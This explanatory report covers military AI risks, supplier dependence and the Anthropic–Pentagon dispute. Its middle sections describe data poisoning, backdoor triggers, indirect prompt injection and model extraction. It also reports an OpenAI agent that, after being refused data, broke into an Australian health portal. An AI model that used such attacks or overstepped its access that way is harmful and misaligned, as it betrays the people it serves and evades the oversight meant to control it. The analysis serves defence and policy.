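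Progress since then has been modest. On 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and would cover how to test advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the two governments were still developing the channel two days later.

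Experts quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* have different incidents in mind. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, expects a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson wants both leaders to hear quickly about incidents involving nuclear command. An uncrewed vessel that fires by mistake fits none of these descriptions well, so the negotiators would have to include military accidents explicitly.

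Triolo also points out that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two must then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Routine alerts could bury an urgent one if the threshold is too low, and officials may spend the first hour arguing over whether to call if it is too high. Armed forces would need a similar rule, because an officer whose vessel has just killed two foreign sailors has good reason to investigate before admitting anything.

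A channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart, according to the Pentagon. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks current relations between the two countries may not allow much more than the September agreement. He still expects talks to help each government understand the risks.

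In the strait example, the channel would have to carry three things within Belland's one-hour deadline: a statement that nobody ordered the shot, evidence to support it, and the time when Arland's vessels will withdraw. The two governments could rehearse this with an invented accident and measure how long the message takes to get from a naval headquarters to the other country's leader. They could repeat the exercise at night and during a public holiday, when fewer senior officials are at work.

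## How can military AI be attacked, deceived or made to leak?

Nobody planned the mistakes in the strait, but an enemy can cause such mistakes deliberately, or use an AI system to learn secrets. Decoys and jamming are old methods that work against people as well as machines. Attacks that exploit the way AI learns are newer, and researchers have shown most of them only in laboratories, where they control the data and can see inside the model. *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025), from the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, cautions that such results may not reflect how well the attacks would work in real operations. According to DARPA, nobody has demonstrated them in operational settings, so the risks to AI on the battlefield "remain largely unknown".

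### Seven kinds of attack

In the border war, the enemy wants to protect its launchers and to hide whether the neighbouring country is preparing to fight. The table lists seven attacks the enemy could try. The entries for each level are judgements about typical cases, not measurements.

| Attack | What the attacker does | Level more at risk | How the defender would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceiving sensors | Builds decoys, or puts patterns on vehicles that make a classifier mislabel them | Tactical | A crew sees what it really hit |
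| Jamming links | Drowns out radio or satellite navigation signals | Tactical | At once if a link fails, later if navigation signals are false |
| Capturing equipment | Takes a crashed drone apart and finds out what fools it | Tactical, then operational if the whole fleet has the same weakness | The loss is obvious, but what the enemy learned is not |
| Corrupting training data | Adds false or mislabelled examples | Operations for image classifiers, strategic for LLMs | Accuracy falls in tests, if there is enough bad data |
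| Planting instructions | Hides commands in a document that an LLM will read | Strategic | Somebody compares the output with the original |
| Extracting data | Questions a model until it reveals secrets | Strategic | Logs show odd questions, or the enemy acts on the secret |
| Tampering before delivery | Alters a model before the armed force receives it | Strategic, if one model serves a whole ministry | Perhaps only when a hidden trigger appears |

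An enemy could combine several of these attacks. For example, it might test patterns against a captured drone and then paint the best one on every launcher. It might not need the drone. *AI Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) explains that an attacker who can query a model often enough can build a copy and practise on that. Nathaniel Bastian, who runs DARPA's research on these threats, says nobody has fully explored how an adversary could combine attacks to do real harm in battle.

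Tampering before delivery is the least documented of the seven, and there seems to be no public case of an enemy altering a military model before it reached the user. (The legal label "supply-chain risk", which a government may apply to a supplier, is a separate matter.) Armed forces are still exposed to such tampering because developers of military AI increasingly start from models and datasets that strangers have published online.

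### How much bad data does it take?

Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, tested this kind of attack at TNO, a Dutch research organisation. They collected 1,456 images of civilian cars, military trucks and tanks, added a small coloured square to some of the training images, and relabelled the vehicles in those images as military trucks. This was meant to create a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only with a certain trigger. An enemy could later stick the same square on a tank, and the software would classify it as a truck.

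The attack worked poorly. With 20 per cent of the training images altered, at most 10 per cent of patched test images fooled the software. With 40 per cent altered, up to 52 per cent did, but the software's score on ordinary images, which combines missed and false identifications, fell from 94 to 72, a drop any competent tester would have noticed. The software also mislabelled ordinary images about as often as patched ones, so it may have learned from bad labels without connecting the patch to trucks. The original version of the attack had done better on larger civilian datasets, fooling software in 49 to 76 per cent of cases with 30 per cent of the images altered. Liezenga and colleagues call for larger military datasets to settle the question.

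Poisoning an LLM may take very little data. The UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and Anthropic found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in an LLM of any size, according to ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*. The word "sudo" triggered the backdoor and made the model produce gibberish, which a defence ministry would soon notice. A backdoor that made a model misjudge a neighbouring country in fluent prose would be much more useful to an enemy, but the experiment doesn't establish that 250 documents could create one.

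Subtler damage can get past ordinary tests. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes medical LLMs that researchers had trained on misinformation, yet which did about as well as clean models on standard medical benchmarks. A defence ministry that relied on a general test could miss similar damage, especially as the commercial models on GenAI.mil learn partly from public text, which anyone can write. ExecutiveGov also reports that the pro-Russian website network Pravda has tried to get AI models to repeat its propaganda, and that popular chatbots cite its sites. Citations alone don't show that the propaganda has altered the models, since a chatbot may find a site through a live search.

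### A deceived drone and a corrupted summary

Suppose the enemy builds a decoy launcher out of plywood and a drone attacks it. The crew see splinters on the video and warn other crews the same day. The force has lost a munition and some time. If every drone uses the same classifier, the trick will work on all of them for a while, but each strike on a decoy leaves wreckage that somebody can examine. A pattern that makes a real launcher look like a farm vehicle is harder to discover because nobody attacks the launcher, though its position is revealed when it fires.

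Now suppose the enemy plants a document that it expects the government's analysts to collect. The document contains a hidden instruction for any LLM that reads it to leave out reports about the barracks near the neighbour's capital. Specialists call this *indirect prompt injection*. If it works, ministers receive a well-written page with nothing about the barracks, and other officials copy that page into their own briefs.

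*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public contest in 2025 and 2026 that tested a very similar trick. In one scenario, a fake marketing email contained instructions for an AI assistant to mark an urgent message as read and leave it out of its summary. The user saw a normal summary. The contest's 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 civilian scenarios. In most scenarios, an attempt counted as a success only if the model took the harmful action and its reply gave no sign of it. About 3 per cent of attempts succeeded. Every model was vulnerable to some attacks, with success rates from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

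Even the lowest success rate offers limited protection against a patient enemy. If attempts succeed independently, an attacker has an even chance of at least one success after 139 tries at 0.5 per cent, and after 8 tries at 8.5 per cent. However, the contestants knew exactly which action they had to trigger and could see the assistant's earlier conversation, and a foreign intelligence service would rarely know as much. Dziemian and colleagues therefore regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks of this type, although they didn't test attacks that unfold over several exchanges. Some of the researchers work for companies whose models were tested, and those companies have since released newer models.

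Some of the contest's attack strategies worked on several families of models, so a second model may not be a reliable check on the first. Two departments using different LLMs could receive the same corrupted picture and take their agreement as confirmation.

Analysts can find corrupted AI summaries by checking them by hand, but this is slow. Suppose a ministry produces 20 summaries a day, an enemy corrupts one in 200, and analysts compare a random 5 per cent with the originals. A corrupted summary would appear every ten days on average, and analysts would take an average of 200 days to find the first, even if they spotted every omission in the summaries they checked. Checking half of all summaries would reduce this to about 20 days, but would take up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

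False information of this sort has already almost caused an international incident. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *The Data Is the Target*, the US military nearly boarded a Chinese commercial ship after an AI system led analysts to believe the ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran. The system had combined intercepted signals with open-source data. Nothing suggests that an enemy planted the error, but an enemy that wanted the same result could publish false shipping records much more easily than it could fake an intercepted signal.

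### Secrets in unclassified records

A model can also leak a secret that no single document contains. Suppose the enemy thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain brigade will move to the border next month. The enemy then finds three unclassified records: an order for tyres, a notice cancelling leave and a contract for drinking water. If each record is three times as likely when the brigade is about to move as when it is not, and the clues are independent, the chance rises to 75 per cent. Spies have long combined clues this way, but an LLM lets them do it with thousands of records at once.

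An armed force's own AI system can also reveal sensitive information by combining records that are each properly protected. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* reports a hypothetical example from Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software. An organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply records, equipment data and deployment plans. A user then asks which units are likely to have problems over the next 60 days. The answer lists the force's weak points, which makes it more sensitive than any of the records the system read. Officials who classify documents one at a time would miss this risk. They would also have to decide which questions each user may ask and how to classify the answers.

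GenAI.mil handled only unclassified work in April 2026, according to The News International's *Can AI protect classified data?* That rule keeps secret documents out, but the system can still work out secrets from unclassified ones.

Classified networks are a stronger barrier because they have no ordinary connection to the internet. Outsiders can't question a model there, and a hidden instruction can't easily send files to the enemy. But the instruction can still get in through the foreign documents that intelligence agencies collect, and isolation doesn't repair a model that somebody tampered with before installation. Isolating a network also does little to limit what its own users can see. In a September 2025 memo about NGC2, a new system that connects soldiers, sensors and commanders, the US Army's chief technology officer wrote that "we cannot control who sees what" (BNN Bloomberg, 2025).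 The officer added that the Army could not see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Anduril, one of the companies involved, replied that the memo was out of date and that the normal development process had already dealt with the problems.

Training on secret material would make this harder. The Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models directly on classified data in accredited data centres, the Greek news site MyPortal reported, citing MIT Technology Review. Aalok Mehta of the Wadhwani AI Center warned that such a model might reveal a secret, such as an agent's name, to military users without the necessary clearance. It is safer to keep the documents in a separate store and let the model look up only those the user may read, though a user with access to many of them could still ask Lee's question. In 2026, US Cyber Command and the National Security Agency set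 up a task force to work out how to run commercial models safely on their most secret networks, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*.

### Agents that exceed their authorisation

An AI agent can break into a computer system without any enemy involved, so keeping adversaries out would not prevent this kind of breach. The best-documented case is civilian. Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first failed to get non-public data from another Australian health agency. It then found a way to run commands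 on the portal's server without a password, read parts of the server's internal files, and created a small test file.

The agent accessed aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, which describes the portal as a legacy system.

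The delay is more worrying. Government systems did not detect the break-in. OpenAI found it by searching billions of past agent runs and had recorded it by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. It began the search because its agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face and others in July. OpenAI took another 29 days to tell the Australian agency. It emailed an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff noticed the email about 36 hours after it arrived. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that Anthony Albanese, the prime minister, said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach.

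In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI agents had also probed US government sites. Both cases show that an agent with a harmless assignment can treat a refusal as an obstacle. Neither was a defence deployment, and they don't show how often a military agent would do the same.

Armed forces already use agents because they can save a lot of time. The leader of a Pentagon team told the conference that MeriTalk covered that an agent the team built with soldiers of the 101st Airborne Division had cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. But suppose an agent at the joint headquarters needs an ally's fuel figures, and the ally's database refuses the request. If the agent finds a way in, the ally will see an intrusion from a military network. If the database belongs to the wavering neighbour, its government may take the intrusion as preparation for an attack. A small operational task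 would then have created a strategic problem, and the headquarters might learn of it only after the neighbour had.

### How well do the defences work?

Armed forces can find faults in their systems by hiring people to attack them before an enemy does, a practice known as *red teaming*. The Defense Health Agency's *2024 Lays the Foundation for Using Artificial Intelligence in Military Medicine* (2025) reports that in late 2024, more than 200 clinicians and analysts tested three LLMs for use in US military medicine and found over 800 potential biases and vulnerabilities. It is unclear from that figure how many were serious or how many were fixed. DARPA's SABER programme plans red-team exercises against uncrewed ground vehicles and then drones, according to AFCEA. One contractor, Kitware (2026), announced its two-year contract only in May 2026, so field results may be some way off. Officials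 told Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that teams on NGC2 now scan new software continuously and review the code of every application. These steps are sensible, but the number of planted faults that the scans catch would be better evidence of security than the amount of checking done.

*Data provenance* is a record of where each image or document came from and who has changed it. It helps detect later tampering, but engineers have to examine the data itself to find files that were false from the start. Liezenga and colleagues built a detector that looks for unusual areas in images. It scored 0.941 on their military pictures, meaning it rated a poisoned image as more suspicious than a clean one about 94 per cent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. Two rival methods scored 0.902 and 0.538.

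But half the images in that test were poisoned. A real dataset would contain a far smaller share, so most alarms would be false, as with warnings of invasion. If 1 per cent of the images are poisoned, and a detector catches 90 per cent of those but wrongly flags 10 per cent of clean ones, only one in 12 flagged images is poisoned. The detector would still give engineers a much shorter list to check by hand.

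Restricting what a model may do is the best defence against planted instructions. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why filters alone won't be enough. An LLM receives commands and data as a single stream of text and predicts what comes next, so, unlike a database, it has no firm way to tell them apart. An attacker can also rephrase a forbidden command in endless ways. He doubts that anyone will ever fully solve the problem, so he would let an LLM that reads an outsider's text do only what that outsider is allowed to do. An assistant that reads strangers' emails, for example, should not be able to delete files or send orders.

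He also recommends logging what the model does and responding to failed requests, which are often an early sign of an attack. This might have helped in the Medicare case, where the agent had already failed to get data from another agency.

Limiting an AI agent's permissions protects military operations better than it protects ministers' decisions. Limits can stop an agent from sending a false order. But a summary can mislead a minister who reads it, and no permission setting can restore a missing sentence about the barracks. David C advises that an LLM may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. On that view, analysts should keep reading the original reports when an omission could lead to war, and use the LLM for the rest.

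As a last resort, people can switch the system off and work without it. Some machines now need less outside help. Defence Blog's *DARPA completes RACER autonomous vehicle testing* (2026) reports that DARPA vehicles have driven off-road at useful speeds without satellite navigation or maps of the route, although nobody was trying to jam or deceive them. Headquarters staff would find the loss of their software harder to manage. The headquarters that used 20 people for targeting work that had once taken 2,000 would be left with about 1 per cent of the old workforce, and few of those 20 might remember the old methods. Commanders could measure the effect by turning the software off without notice for two days during an exercise and counting how many targets the staff can still check properly.

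## What does dependence on commercial suppliers put at risk?

A headquarters can lose its targeting software, with no way to restore it, if the commercial supplier fails, withdraws the service or refuses the ministry's terms. The problem is worst under *vendor lock-in*, when dependence on one supplier has become too costly or slow to end.

Armed forces depend on technology companies in at least five ways. The entries below are judgements about typical cases.

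| What the supplier provides | What a sudden loss does to a unit in action | What lasting dependence does to a ministry |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Slows analysis and planning, unless a copy runs on military computers | The supplier's training and terms limit what the ministry can do with AI |
| Cloud (rented computing and storage) | Cuts off every program and file kept there | Large archives are slow to move, and the supplier's home government may have power over them |
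| Data platform, such as Maven | Takes away the shared picture, so staff return to separate screens and phone calls | Records, procedures and training all fit one product |
| Communications network | Cuts contact with drones and headquarters within seconds | The supplier can influence where the country is able to fight |
| Supplier's own staff | Leaves faults unrepaired | The ministry loses the skills to judge what it buys |

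How quickly the loss of a supplier takes effect depends largely on where its product runs. The best public evidence about models comes from a lawsuit between the US Defense Department and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems, and can't see what users ask it. Anthropic can't patch the model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement, which the department and its cloud providers test before use. If Anthropic stopped supplying the department, staff could keep using the old model, though it would gradually fall behind newer ones. A satellite operator, by contrast, can cut off a customer immediately.

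A data platform is less likely to fail in the middle of a battle but is probably the hardest of the five to leave. Suppose a ministry pays 20 million pounds a year for one, and a rival supplier offers an equally good platform for 15 million. If moving the records and retraining staff would cost 60 million, the savings would take 12 years to cover the move. The ministry will probably stay, even if its current supplier then insists on terms it dislikes. If the records were in a format that rivals could read and the move cost only 10 million, the savings would cover it in two years.

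Suppliers can also influence what a ministry thinks it needs. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth commissioned Project Meridian to recommend how the United States should keep its military advantage. Its co-leaders include Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, and Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril. Three watchdog groups sued over the project's secrecy and membership, and a judge ordered its records preserved, according to IBTimes UK's *Judge Calls Elon Musk and Pete Hegseth's Pentagon Panel 'Entirely Opaque'*. MITRE, the non-profit organisation running the project, said that participating companies would gain no advantage in government purchases. Even without favouring individual companies, however, a panel can favour an industry by recommending the kind of equipment it sells.

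### Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By January 2026 the terms allowed the department to use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations. The terms had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were contractual, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

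In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's AI platform. According to the California court, the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove all but two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably. He also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with information about Americans. On 9 January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every departmental contract for AI services.

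Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would treat the company as a danger to national security, declaring it a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the department and its partners. Alternatively, he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to make it supply Claude without the limits.

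Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Defense Department and others. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the armed forces could do any business with Anthropic. He also required Anthropic to keep serving the department for up to six months. The campaign against Iran began the following day, reportedly with Claude running inside Maven. The phase-out is good evidence of dependence, because the government was unwilling to immediately give up a product it had just called a risk.

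The formal designation came on 3 March under two laws. It rested on a four-page memo in which Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. On 4 March, Michael commented on the draft contract in an email to Amodei, writing, "I think we are very close here." The next day, the department's chief information officer told its components to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

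Accounts differ on whether the contract itself ended. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, an entry in a database of US court cases, states that the department cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation. In the California case, the government argued that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet been terminated. The judge said this was because her order of 26 March had temporarily blocked the government's actions.

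### One record, two rulings

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the designation relied on two laws. The California case concerned a 2010 law that covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, heard the case under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product.

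The California judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had punished the company for its public criticism, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had gone beyond what the 2010 law allowed. She noted that the government's reasons had changed. On 17 March, Michael told the court that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government eventually conceded that Claude was technically no riskier than any other opaque AI model, and relied on its distrust of Anthropic.

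In April, the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case, citing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" during an active war. On 25 September it upheld the designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that the majority found the department's worry about an uncooperative model reasonable. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would break its terms of use. The majority held that the 2018 law doesn't require malicious intent, but the dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, disagreed.

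According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority concluded that the way Anthropic trains Claude could constrain operations even without a remote off switch. This is a real technical concern, since developers do train models to refuse some requests. But the evidence for it was thin. The refusals apparently occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency that was using the ordinary commercial Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The concern also applies to every supplier that trains its models to refuse any requests.

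The courts disagreed most directly about motive. Lin concluded that Anthropic's public statements had led to the punishment, whereas the D.C. Circuit found "no causal connection" and blamed the failed negotiations, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The law firm criticises the appeal ruling and fears that other contractors, such as a logistics company that refuses to send staff into a war zone without enough protection, could face the same treatment.

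On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government urged them to refuse on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, with the request still pending, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings in favour of the executive since 2018.

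Both rulings stand for now. The California court permanently blocked the wider bans and the designation under the 2010 law, while the designation under the 2018 law remains in force. Contractors must therefore remove Anthropic's products from defence work if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

### Who should set the limits?

One democratic argument against letting a company restrict lawful military action is that voters can remove a government that misuses force but not a chief executive. A company may also misunderstand an operation or change its mind during a war. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told the department at a meeting in December 2025 to call them in real time if it needed an exception to either limit. A commander facing an attack would hardly have time for that call, and a foreign government could pressure whoever answered it.

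A company can reply that it knows how its product fails. If a manufacturer warned that a helicopter's engine would stall in sandstorms, an air force would be foolish to make it delete the warning. Anthropic's objection to autonomous warfare is largely technical in this way. Its objection to mass surveillance is more political, because it held that a lawful use could still be wrong. If testing shows that the model has become reliable, the technical objection should weaken, but the political one would remain.

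An "any lawful use" clause also offers limited protection, because the government's own lawyers usually decide what is lawful, often in secret, and legislators may take years to respond to new technology. US policy does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, so the clause would allow a model to control one if the commander met the policy's conditions.

Most of the disagreement is about what a government may do after a supplier refuses a request. Lin accepted that the Defense Department was free to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch. Ending the contract would have preserved both the government's freedom to act and Anthropic's right to refuse. Cutting the company off from other customers goes much further. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's argument that the ruling puts US businesses at risk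 of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands. Compelling suppliers could also make weapons less safe if engineers learn that their employer may lose its contracts when they report a weakness.

The argument about vetoes is strongest when a government has no alternative supplier. One company's refusal is an inconvenience if three suppliers offer equally good models, but its terms of use can determine national policy if it has the only usable model. Limits that both sides agree on before a contract starts do less harm than a company's power to give or withhold permission during an operation, because planners know about the limits and can buy another product for the forbidden tasks.

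### What other suppliers have accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. The excerpts it published allow the department to use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said that the contract tied the department to the rules on surveillance and autonomous weapons in force when it was signed. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo that later leaked. He was not a neutral judge, because Anthropic had just lost the business to OpenAI, but the published clause on autonomous weapons adds little to existing US policy.

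In February 2026, news outlets reported that xAI, Musk's AI company, had also accepted use for all lawful purposes in classified work. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's many other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. The full contracts are not public, so outsiders can't check whether any of them limit use.

These terms continued a trend of AI companies loosening their limits on military use. In January 2024 OpenAI removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policies, while keeping a ban on developing weapons. Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and their contractors that November. In February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. By that summer Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Pentagon agreement with the same maximum value as Anthropic's. Companies can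 reverse these policies just as quickly, so neither campaigners nor defence planners should treat them as permanent.

### Allies that buy from abroad

An ally that relies on an American company depends on two decision-makers, the company and the US government. In March 2025 NATO bought a version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir for its operational headquarters, only about six months after setting out what it needed. Buying a system already in use has advantages over spending years developing one, and shared software should help allied staffs work together. But if the US government ordered Palantir to drop a component that NATO staff relied on, European members might have little say.

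A government can cut off access to a commercial supplier's products. In March 2025, the US government suspended Ukraine's access to US-purchased satellite images from the American company Maxar, as part of a pause in intelligence support. Maxar had not chosen to withdraw, so even a contract with Ukraine promising reliable service might not have prevented the loss.

Starlink has been vital to Ukraine's defence, since it connects drone crews, artillery and headquarters where Russia has destroyed or jammed other links. In September 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate coverage near Crimea for an attack on Russia's fleet, saying that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered coverage cut during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022, which SpaceX disputed. In July 2025 a software failure took the network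 down worldwide for about two and a half hours, and a Ukrainian commander reported outages along the whole front. Failures and refusals affect crews in much the same way, but the government can plan for outages with spare radios, while a refusal may force it to change its war aims.

A supplier's control can also help its customer. In February 2026 SpaceX and Ukraine introduced a list of approved terminals, which blocked many that Russian forces had obtained.

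In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, was storing vast numbers of intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud service. After a review, Microsoft disabled some of the unit's storage and AI services that September. Its president, Brad Smith, said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians. The Guardian reported that the unit had already moved the data and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The unit was not very dependent on Microsoft, because it had time to prepare and a rival supplier was willing to take its business. Microsoft could therefore end its own involvement without necessarily ending the surveillance.

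European governments are trying to reduce their dependence in different ways. The French defence ministry has signed a framework agreement with Mistral, a French developer, to run its models on infrastructure that France controls. Germany's armed forces have chosen a version of Google's cloud that is disconnected from the internet, so Google can't simply switch it off remotely, although they still need Google for updates. The European Union plans to build IRIS², a network of about 290 satellites that will cost about 10.6 billion euros and is expected to reach full service around 2030. It will have far fewer satellites than Starlink, and it can't help an army that loses its connection before it enters service. National suppliers also create a risk of lock-in, because a government that has spent billions on a domestic company may find it politically difficult to switch to another supplier.

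### What would make it easier to leave?

Ministries can choose from several remedies, and the evidence for most of them is weak. The cost ratings are rough judgements.

| Remedy | Cost | Evidence and main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Several suppliers | High: duplicate contracts, testing and training | The Pentagon had alternatives to Claude in 2026, but suppliers may share a cloud |
| Open-weight models, which users can download and run themselves | Moderate to high: the ministry needs computers and engineers | The developer can't withdraw a downloaded copy, but may stop releasing new ones |
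| Escrow, in which a third party holds the software for release if the supplier fails | Low to moderate | Long used for ordinary software, little tested for large AI models |
| Data rights, which let the ministry export its records in a usable format | Low at signing, high later | Directly reduces the cost of moving, but doesn't replace the software |
| Exit tests, in which staff practise changing supplier | Moderate: mostly staff time | Would produce direct evidence, but few results are public |

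A second supplier gives much less protection if both depend on the same thing. Suppose a headquarters uses two models, each with a 5 per cent chance of becoming unavailable in a given year. If the causes are independent, the chance of losing both is 0.25 per cent. If both also run on a cloud that has a 2 per cent chance of failing, that chance rises about ninefold, to 2.2 per cent. Moving one of the models elsewhere would reduce the risk far more than paying for a third on the same cloud, which would hardly help.

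Replacing one model with another can also change the advice ministers receive, even if nobody has decided to change policy. In the nuclear benchmark described earlier, some models recommended nuclear options far more often than others. A ministry would therefore need to test a replacement model on its own past questions before using it.

Open-weight models give a ministry the most control over day-to-day use, because it can inspect them, adapt them and run them without the supplier's permission. They also make the ministry responsible for security, including the risk that someone tampered with the model before the ministry downloaded it. Escrow is of limited use, because a classified network may already hold a working copy of the model, and a copy in escrow would become outdated just as fast. To produce a successor, the ministry would need the training data, enormous computing power and people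 who know how to use both.

A ministry that hasn't yet signed would probably get the most for its money by securing data rights, since the supplier is still competing for the contract. Besides raw files, those rights should cover officers' corrections, target histories and the links between records, which may be what makes a platform useful and are easily lost in an export. Ministries also need a list of the products embedded in other products. After the designation, defence contractors had to work out where their own services relied on Claude, and trade associations told the California court that members might have to re-engineer what they sold to the government.

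There is some evidence that users can switch suppliers when they must. One of Anthropic's partners replaced Claude with a competing model to serve a contract with the US Food and Drug Administration. That was civilian work, and nothing public shows how long the change took or whether the results got worse. The Defense Department's removal of Claude is a much larger test. The department's deadline for ending all activity involving Anthropic was 30 September 2026. It could publish how many systems were affected, what the replacements cost and which tasks staff had to do by hand.

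A ministry can learn most of this without a dispute with its supplier. Once a year, a headquarters could give a rival supplier a copy of its exported records and two weeks to set up a working replacement. Staff would then use the replacement to repeat a past week's planning, with cases whose answers they know, and count the missing records, extra hours and errors. If the rival can't read the records at all, it is better to find out while the old system still works.

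## Who oversees automated decisions in defence, and does the oversight work?

A headquarters that changes suppliers still needs somebody outside it to check what its software does. The table shows who has that job in countries such as Britain and the United States. The weaknesses it lists are judgements about typical cases.

| Overseer | Level | What they check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
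| Weapons lawyers | Operations | Whether a new weapon is lawful | Software that only recommends may not count as a weapon |
| Test organisations | Operations | Whether a system works as specified | An enemy changes the conditions |
| Commanders | Operations | Each plan or strike | They are under pressure to act fast |
| Ministers | Strategic | Whether to adopt a system or follow its advice | Their own advisers use the tools |
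| Auditors and inspectors general | Both | Whether the ministry follows its own rules | They report late and can only recommend |
| Parliaments | Mostly strategic | Laws, budgets and the government's conduct | They depend on what the government discloses |
| Courts | Both | Whether officials broke the law | They seldom rule on decisions to go to war |

The lawyers' review comes from Article 36 of a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires member states to check whether a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law. The United States hasn't joined the protocol but reviews its weapons under its own rules. Lawyers disagree about whether software that ranks targets is a "means or method of warfare". If it isn't, a ministry can buy it without this review.

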